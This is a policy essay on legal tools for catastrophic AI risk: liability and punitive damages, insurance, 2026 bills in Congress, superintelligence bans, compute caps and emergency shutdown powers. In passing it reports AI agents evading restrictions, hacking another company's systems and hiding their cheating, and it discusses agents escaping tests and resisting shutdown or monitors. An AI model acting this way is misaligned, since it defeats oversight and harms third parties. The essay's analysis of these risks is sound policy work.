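In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the resulting loss. Judges seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but economists often use it to analyse what the law encourages.

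Suppose a $10 million precaution would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage. It would prevent $100 million in expected damage, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. But if the developer has only $50 billion to lose, including the value of its business, its expected loss is at most a ten-thousandth of that, or $5 million. On average it would save money by skipping the precaution, even though an accident would bankrupt it. The precaution would be worth the price to the developer only if it had more than $100 billion to lose.

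Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It affects which dangers a company works on as well as how much it spends. Another $10 million precaution might remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $20 billion accident. The company could pay for that accident in full, so its expected saving is the same as society's, $20 million. A company thinking only about liability would buy this precaution and ignore the one worth five times as much to society.

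Extinction, the extreme case, adds nothing to the damages a company can expect to pay, because no one would be left to sue. Executives have a personal reason to be careful, since they would die too. But they might accept a small risk to their own lives to gain great wealth or stay ahead of a competitor, and everyone else would bear that risk without having agreed to it.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor now at the University of Houston, tried to solve this problem in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any court to make the company pay for it. Because nobody could collect those damages afterwards, Weil proposes that courts award them early, as punitive damages, when a smaller accident shows that a company was taking an uninsurable risk. Courts normally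 reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

For example, suppose the developer above also has a 1% chance each year of a $100 million accident with the same cause as the trillion-dollar catastrophe. The catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and the company would be unable to pay $950 billion of the damage. The expected unpaid damage is therefore $95 million a year. Because the smaller accident happens once a century on average, a court would have to add $9.5 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million in compensation to charge the company for that unpaid damage. The company would then face the full expected cost of its conduct and buy the $10 million precaution.

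The award in this example is 95 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution. Judges may also consider harm that could have happened, which helps Weil, but they have never done so for anything on this scale.

Estimating the uninsurable part is an even bigger obstacle. If the catastrophe were extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, an annual chance of one in a billion would justify an award of $8 billion in the same accident. A chance of one in a million would justify $8 trillion, which no company could pay, so the judgment-proof problem would return. A jury would have to choose between such figures after hearing experts who disagree as widely as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. A defender of the proposal can fairly answer that ignoring the risk means setting it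 at zero, which is also a guess, but a defendant facing an $8 trillion bill could reasonably ask for better evidence.

The method also needs smaller accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might be one, since it did limited damage and revealed a serious failure of control. But if a model behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, there would be no earlier accident for a court to rule on. Companies might also learn to suppress the minor accidents that lead to lawsuits without fixing what caused them.

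Another objection is that the proposal would discourage useful work. If a model helps find a cure for a disease, its developer collects only a fraction of the benefit, but under Weil's scheme it would pay for all the expected harm. The developer might then abandon a model that would have done more good than harm. Governments could offset this with prizes or subsidies for valuable uses, though they would have to estimate the benefits as well.

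### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Developers would then pay every year for the risk of a remote loss. If an insurer covered the whole $1 trillion in the example, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year. A developer that took the $10 million precaution could ask the insurer to remove that charge, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards before agreeing.

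No insurer could sell cover close to the combined capital of all US property and casualty insurers. With a limit of $10 billion, an insurer would expect to pay only $1 million a year for the catastrophe, so it could offer no more than that as a premium discount. Compulsory insurance therefore works well for losses up to the policy limit but has no effect beyond it.

Insurers also lack data on how often agents escape from tests and how much damage they do. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. If Congress required cover before insurers were willing to sell it, this would in effect ban development, possibly without anyone intending it.

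The nuclear industry had the same difficulty. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let it start operating by limiting total liability for an accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. The limit was 8% of the $7 billion in property damage that Brookhaven had estimated for a severe accident. Today reactor owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, owners owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do. For a serious accident, owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

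An AI version of Price-Anderson would give victims a source of money and developers a reason to watch one another. But the United States has more than 90 reactors and only a handful of frontier developers. If there were five, each would have to promise more than $3 billion to reach the same $16 billion total. A cap would also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents that liability is meant to create. If liability stopped at $16 billion, the expected cost of the trillion-dollar accident to the whole industry would be $1.6 million a year, less than the $5 million that a single company faces without a cap. Congress # created Price-Anderson to pay for nuclear accidents and never relied on it alone to prevent them; a regulator also checks reactor owners' equipment.

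### The proposals of 2026

Existing law is weakest where an AI agent does something that only people can be guilty of. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and lets victims sue if they have at least $5,000 in losses. Dickinson Wright explains that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Stanciuc notes Weil's warning that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that "no one could be liable under current law".

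Some scholars would treat the company like an employer, who is responsible for wrongs that employees commit at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a wrong.

The table sets out how three proposals in Congress would deal with the gap.

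| Proposal | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to show | What it leaves to courts |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' duty of care | A failure to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | What counts as enough care, and whether the government was right to block a model |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, for operators | The operator knowingly ran an agent, and hacking damage followed from recklessness | Where recklessness begins |
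| AI Agent Accountability Act, for developers | The developer had reason to know that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Which safeguards are reasonable, and what gives a company reason to know |
| CLAIM Act, the House draft of 7 October | The developer's model caused the harm | Causation and the amount of damages |

The Senate plan is the least specific. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators were considering a federal power to block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court. The negotiators published no text before their talks stalled. It is unclear whether an injured person could sue under the duty of care. If only the commerce secretary could enforce that duty, it would be closer to regulation than to liability.

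Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes civil and criminal liability for developers who "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop offenders. OpenAI would find it hard to deny knowledge because it rated its own models High and then Critical in cybersecurity. A developer that ran no such tests might say it had no reason to know, though after the events of July a judge may not accept that. Civil law often uses the word "reasonable", but Murphy wants executives to face prison, and a criminal defendant could argue that the bill gave no fair notice of which safeguards it required.

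MeriTalk's summary also refers to an agent that "recklessly causes" damage. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk, and a court would struggle to find that state of mind in software. Hawley has said he means users who deploy agents recklessly, which a court could judge more easily.

Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Courts could therefore avoid the hardest technical question, whether the developer was careful enough, but would still have to decide what the AI agent caused and how much of the blame belongs to the business that used it. Crowell & Moring groups the draft with the Hawley bill as a response to hacking, a much narrower concern than the catastrophic harm in the Future of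 Life Institute's model bill.

Two older proposals rely on product liability. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect, as Bexis (2025) summarises it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's similar draft of March 2026 would not require victims to show that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026). Courts would have to interpret that phrase.

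Her draft would also make some contracts unenforceable. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term doesn't bind the hospital patient, who never signed it, but it can shift the final cost from the company that built the model to a small firm that cannot change the model.

### Whether liability only postpones the details

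Liability lets a legislature write less detailed rules when the harm is small enough for a company to pay for. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary presents this as a strength of the AI LEAD Act, which prescribes no specific safety steps and relies on the prospect of lawsuits to make products safer. Congress would not have to know whether isolating test computers or monitoring agents' messages prevents more escapes. The developer, which knows more about this, would have a reason to find out.

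Under negligence law, judges and juries still have to fill in much of the detail later. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". A judge who granted that request would need to decide who may approve the guardrails and what they must achieve. The FRONTIER Act would give similar questions to an official with technical staff and the power to revise the answer. The judge would have only the evidence the two sides chose to present, and a three-year lawsuit would end long after the company had replaced the model.

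Strict liability leaves a court less to decide than negligence does, because the court doesn't have to define adequate care. The court still needs records that connect a model to an injury, and a company has little reason to keep records that could be used against it. Even a legislature that prefers lawsuits to rules therefore needs at least one specific rule, requiring developers to preserve agents' logs and test results. It can write that rule without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

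When damage exceeds a company's assets, liability mostly postpones the problem of estimating the risk. A jury setting punitive damages or a legislature deciding how much insurance to require still has to put a number on the uninsurable risk, and neither has better evidence than the agencies and forecasters who have already tried. After extinction, there would be no trial. Lawsuits over smaller failures might still make extinction less likely, but only if those failures come first and have the same causes.

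## Rules for dangers that cannot be specified in advance

Threat models and lawsuits over smaller failures do little to prevent a catastrophe that happens in a way nobody has thought of. Some people who warn about AI consider this the main weakness of ordinary safety law, because they expect a system much better than humans at planning and science to find ways of causing harm that nobody has listed. A legislature that agrees with them could ban such a system, limit the resources for building one, or let an official stop it in an emergency.

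### The argument about unlisted dangers

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can be confident that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligent AI, even without knowing how the AI would win. Similarly, a general in 1500 preparing to face a modern army could have planned a defence against every weapon he knew, but he would not have known to plan for drones.

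A list also works less well against an opponent than against accidents. If a developer blocked nine of a test environment's ten exits, that would prevent about 90% of escapes by agents that came across exits at random. But an agent that keeps trying will probably find the tenth, so blocking the other nine may only delay it.

The July attack on Hugging Face gives this some support. OpenAI's agents kept looking for ways around their restrictions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they also tried to hide their cheating while admitting to one another that it went against their instructions. But much of what happened was already on existing lists of dangers. Researchers had long discussed AI systems escaping from containment, and security teams routinely deal with stolen credentials. Cotra was mostly surprised by the scale.

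Critics reply that an unlisted danger can justify any restriction. Someone could claim that a new vaccine or a particle accelerator might cause a disaster in a way nobody has imagined, and no experiment could prove them wrong. The restriction might also have unlisted dangers, such as preventing an AI system that would have detected the next pandemic. Without other evidence, a European court would probably call an unlisted danger purely hypothetical.

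Supporters have a good answer to the comparison with vaccines, which is that a vaccine doesn't search for ways around safety rules. Their argument therefore applies only to systems that can plan better than the people supervising them. A legislature would still need evidence that a system has this ability and might use it against people, and some idea of how much the lists leave out.

Incident reports could help with that last question. If companies reported 40 escapes, and 12 of them used routes that nobody had listed beforehand, the lists would be missing about 30% of current agents' escapes. If that share fell over the years, researchers would seem to be getting better at predicting escape routes. Neither the share nor its trend would be much evidence about a far more capable system, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

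The argument is more useful for choosing a type of rule than for deciding how strict it should be. It supports rules that don't depend on knowing how the harm would happen, such as a duty to keep a system easy to shut down. It can't establish whether the danger is large enough to justify stopping all advanced AI research.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A ban on superintelligence requires no account of how the harm would happen. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces the idea to debates early this century, in which Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom warned that self-improving AI could quickly escape human oversight. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the United States and Britain now have bills for such a ban.

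Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a summary of the American bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced the bill on 23 September. The definition in the bill is narrower in some respects than the one in the summary.

| Part of the ban | Summary of 3 September | Bill introduced on 23 September, as described by its sponsors and reporters |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or would do so after an easy modification | Exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains |
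| Power over humanity | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Particular abilities | Not in the definition, though a press release that day added subverting shutdown commands | A separate ban on "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans |

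Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains the September 3 wording, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* contains the addition about shutdown commands. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* contains the sponsors' later wording. Stan's (2026) *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* gives the same two-part definition from the bill in slightly different words.

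Crowell & Moring describes the definition differently, as a list that includes accelerating AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. These items probably come from the separate list of precursors. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says that list also covers helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

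### Whether current models already qualify

The September 3 summary might cover existing models, which translate, program and answer exam questions better than most adults. It doesn't specify whether "human" means an ordinary person or an expert. If a model beat the average adult at 80 of 100 mental tasks and the best specialists at 30, a prosecutor could call either result a broad range. The later wording, "exceeds" and "most domains", would cover that model if it is compared with average adults but not if it is compared with specialists.

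A government laboratory could run this test once somebody had chosen the tasks and the people to compare the model with. Those choices would largely determine the result. A list of school subjects would favour the model, while one with more long projects, such as running a business for a year, would favour people.

Nobody has a direct test for whether an AI system could disempower humanity. Assessors could measure how well it can hack, persuade people and copy itself to other computers, then try to judge whether the combination was enough. That judgment would require a threat model, which brings back the problem the ban was supposed to avoid. Only a takeover would be conclusive evidence, and by then the government might be unable to supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems as the sponsors plan.

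The precursor abilities are much easier to test, and current models already show several of them. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers and tried to hide it. Coding models speed up AI research, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions could count as modifying its functions. If a single precursor were enough, the ban could apply to many products now on sale as well as to a future superintelligence, though Congress might intend that.

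### Fair notice for a 20-year sentence

People who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike someone building a bomb, an engineer training a model may not know until she has finished whether it will exceed human performance in most domains, and experts may still disagree afterwards.

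The phrase about easy modification in the September summary makes this worse. A developer could train and publish a model that falls short of the definition, and a stranger could then discover an easy way to improve it. A court applying the vagueness doctrine might well object to a long sentence in such a case, although the charge would be easier to defend if prosecutors proved that the defendant knew the model met the definition. Congress could also have the new agency publish its tests first and punish only people who continue after a model fails them.

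Several employees of AI companies support the ban despite these difficulties. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Someone who thinks existential catastrophe is likely could reasonably prefer an imprecise ban to no ban.

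Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reports. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

The ban would also be permanent. In 2025 Hinton, Bengio and others called for a prohibition that would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely. A draft bill on data centres from the U.S. Senate (2026) quotes their statement. The prohibition they proposed could be lifted if researchers solved the control problem, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a consensus. A permanent ban avoids that question, and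 Congress could still repeal it.

### Compute caps

The same bill contains a restriction that an inspector could check. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, Stan reports.

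At the chip prices used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, so the pause would affect many companies smaller than OpenAI. Its end date depends on politics. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who wanted it over could end it sooner by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter cap. It is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Member countries would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, in a monitored facility.

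The limit on chips makes the other limits easier to enforce. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden group could not quickly build a very large model. The same chips would reach the 10^22 level in 18 days, however, so some training that should be monitored could escape monitoring.

The draft treaty's cap on training compute requires no test for superintelligence and no explanation of how it might kill anyone. The cap would also prevent a lot of useful work. Training the model underlying DeepSeek's R1, for example, took more than three times the compute allowed. MIRI's researchers want people to keep access to current applications they consider safe, but companies could not train replacements as large as DeepSeek's model.

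Better training methods would weaken this cap over time, as they weaken a fixed coverage threshold, so the draft treaty also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's power use, but they have no similar way to detect research on someone's laptop. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would also face a serious free-speech challenge.

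### Limits on AI that builds AI

Casar says the American bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Crowell & Moring reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban recursive self-improvement, and that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to bar models capable of it until other safeguards are in place.

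A ban on using capable AI systems to improve other AI systems would target a process that could plausibly produce a superintelligent system, whatever that system did next. The word "capable" is a problem because any model that writes good software can help to improve another model, so the ban might cover most coding assistants. A ban that applied only when no human was involved would be easy to avoid, since a company could have an employee press a button.

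A legislature could regulate the conduct instead, for example by requiring a named person to approve each training run above a certain size when an AI agent proposes it. Inspectors could compare the approvals with computer logs. They should also check how many runs each person approves, because someone who approves 400 in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each and probably isn't checking them. The earlier proposal to act when progress becomes five times faster could catch a company whose approvals are a formality, but only after the speed-up has begun.

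Khanna's bill would also create criminal offences. One, which it calls a crime against humanity, is deploying a model that destroys a civilian population. That offence is specific, but a prosecution would come too late for the victims. The bill would also punish company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. Those acts are also specific, and a prosecutor could prove them before anyone was hurt.

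### Red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, announced at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. The call did not specify the lines, but its organisers gave examples, such as giving AI control over nuclear weapons, letting systems copy themselves without permission, and building a system that people cannot shut down.

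Some of these lines are easy to state. A country can order that only a human may launch a nuclear weapon, though other countries may struggle to verify that it has complied. A line against self-copying needs an agreed test.

A set of red lines is also a list, so it can leave out the danger that matters. The line against systems that people can't shut down has this problem least, because it covers loss of control however it happens. But it works only if testers can detect that a system would resist shutdown before it has a chance to.

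Governments are unlikely to meet the deadline. According to Roll Call, Trump told the General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he presented AI development as a race. Countries could still agree on a narrow limit, such as the one on nuclear weapons, without agreeing that superintelligence is dangerous.

### Two emergency powers

An emergency power lets officials wait until a particular danger appears before judging it. Two U.S. House bills would each create such a power, with different triggers and safeguards. The terms below come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act and from the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

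| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| First review | Expedited hearing, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit stated |
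| Review by a court | District court, after a final order | Appeals court, on a petition within 60 days |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger leaves no time. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. The person who decides may be an official the secretary has chosen.

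A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. If the provisional order runs its full 45 days first, the two orders could halt a company for 135 days before the first renewal. The secretary must lift the order once the company meets its conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. Anyone who wilfully violates it faces up to ten years in prison.

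The company can challenge a final order in court, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful or unreasonable by the standard courts apply to agency decisions. No court can review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. If the secretary let the provisional order expire, a company might lose 45 days of business without a judge ever considering the evidence.

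### What "imminent" means

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one, without specifying a number of hours or months. These words describe the risk rather than the harm, so a risk could count as imminent even if the harm is far off.

A model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon for an attack that would need about two years of preparation. The harm would not be imminent in the ordinary sense, but the secretary could argue that the definition already applies because the risk is present as soon as people can use the model. Under that reading, the emergency power would cover nearly any catastrophic risk, whether or not there was an emergency.

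A court might reject that reading and give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court similarly considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when it interpreted a very broad statutory definition of the term. Congress could avoid the argument by requiring evidence that serious harm might happen before the ordinary procedures could prevent it.

### What an official would need to know on the day

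The July attack shows how little an official might know when considering an emergency order, which has to identify a developer and a model. For the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible, the commerce secretary would have known about an attack but not whom to serve with an order. A report in late May about the agents' message board would have named OpenAI but would hardly have been evidence of a catastrophe.

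Even with the right company on the telephone, the secretary would need answers to several questions:

- Is this a frontier model? If it used fewer than 10^26 operations, the power does not apply.
- Are the agents still running, and on whose computers? The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them. It cannot stop a copy on a stranger's server.
- What could the agents do next? The secretary has to connect them to a harm large enough to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.
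- Which restriction would help? Suspending every model at the company might also switch off the ones that monitor the agents.
- Is there time for notice? If the agents can read the company's email, a warning might reach them too.

Staff could prepare for some of this by keeping a register of large models and a telephone number at each company that someone always answers. The third question is much harder because staff would have to produce a threat model in a few hours. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order if the secretary has published relevant methods, but not before a provisional order.

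Outside verifiers must refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. That could be too slow. If the damage from an incident started at $1 million and doubled every six hours, it would pass $1 billion after 60 hours, 12 hours before the deadline.

### Shutdown requirements

The AI Kill Switch Act would deal with part of this problem by requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. Lawmakers can require this without knowing why a system might become dangerous. They could strengthen the duty by requiring drills, such as stopping every copy of a model within ten minutes while an inspector watches.

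Under the bill's text, the secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred before ordering a shutdown. This is a narrower basis than the sponsors suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the secretary could order a shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

But that incident need not be a catastrophe. One of the four kinds is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three, which require no harm, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. If a model hid what it was doing from its monitors, the secretary could act before the model hurt anyone.

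The phrase about unintended goals is very broad. If a customer asks an agent to find the cheapest flight and it collects loyalty points instead, it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The secretary's response must be proportionate to the incident, so a nationwide shutdown over loyalty points would surely fail in court. But a large company might have such minor incidents every day, and an official could cite any of them as a reason to intervene.

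The shutdown requirement works only while a company controls its model, because the developer cannot switch off copies that someone has downloaded or stolen. Rep. Ted Lieu argued in August that Congress should act this year because advanced models with unpublished weights were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A shutdown switch is most likely to work on models of this kind.

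The two bills may also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such action only by referring to that section, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't do. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could argue that a homeland security order was really about imminent catastrophic risk and therefore unenforceable. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence to either bill.

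### False alarms and late action

Officials have made both kinds of mistake with much better information than an AI regulator would have. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu at a US Army base, the federal government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that did not occur. The vaccine was linked to roughly one extra case of a serious nerve disorder per 100,000 recipients.

The Federal Aviation Administration made the opposite mistake with the Boeing 737 MAX. After a crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had the power to ground the planes but left them in service while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash killed 157 people the following March.

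For AI, the balance depends heavily on how long an order lasts. Suppose that suspending a major model costs its developer and customers $100 million a day, and that a genuine emergency would do $1 trillion in damage unless somebody stopped it. A 45-day suspension costs $4.5 billion, so it is worthwhile if at least one alarm in about 220 is genuine. A three-day suspension costs $300 million, so it is worthwhile if at least one in about 3,300 is genuine. This is a reason to make the first order short and easy to issue, and to require better evidence for an extension. The argument assumes that three days are enough to tell a false alarm from a real one.

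The harm from false alarms continues after a model comes back. Customers such as hospitals may need a backup, and the Kill Switch Act sensibly directs officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. Companies may also stop looking for problems if every report could lead to a suspension. The Act would let officials reduce the penalty for a company that voluntarily disclosed its violation, but the company would still lose business during a shutdown.

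### Which powers need the least detail

An emergency order needs the least detail in the statute because Congress can leave nearly everything to the official who issues it, who then has only a few hours to work out the details. A compute cap requires lawmakers to choose a number, but inspectors need little judgement to apply it. A shutdown requirement needs neither a forecast nor a threat model, so it is a sensible first step even for a legislature that doubts the warnings. A superintelligence ban takes only a sentence to write, but nobody can enforce it fairly without a test for superintelligence. Each of these tools is also open to abuse.

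| Tool | A likely abuse |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | A prosecutor charges one of several companies with equally capable models |
| Compute cap | Governments exempt their own military projects, or use the cap to protect companies that already have strong models |
| Limit on self-improvement | Inspectors pass a company's research secrets to a competitor or another agency |
| Red lines | Countries agree only on lines that none of them wanted to cross |
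| Emergency order | An official suspends a company that has criticised the president, just before an important launch |
| Shutdown order | After an incident, an official has a company cut off users the government dislikes |

The FRONTIER Act's time limits and reports to Congress would make abuse of emergency orders harder to hide. The bill has no similar protection against an official who refuses to act. The commerce secretary "may" issue an order but is not required to, and the bill's exclusivity clause would stop other federal officials from acting on the same grounds. Under a president who calls the danger a hoax, the secretary might never use the power.
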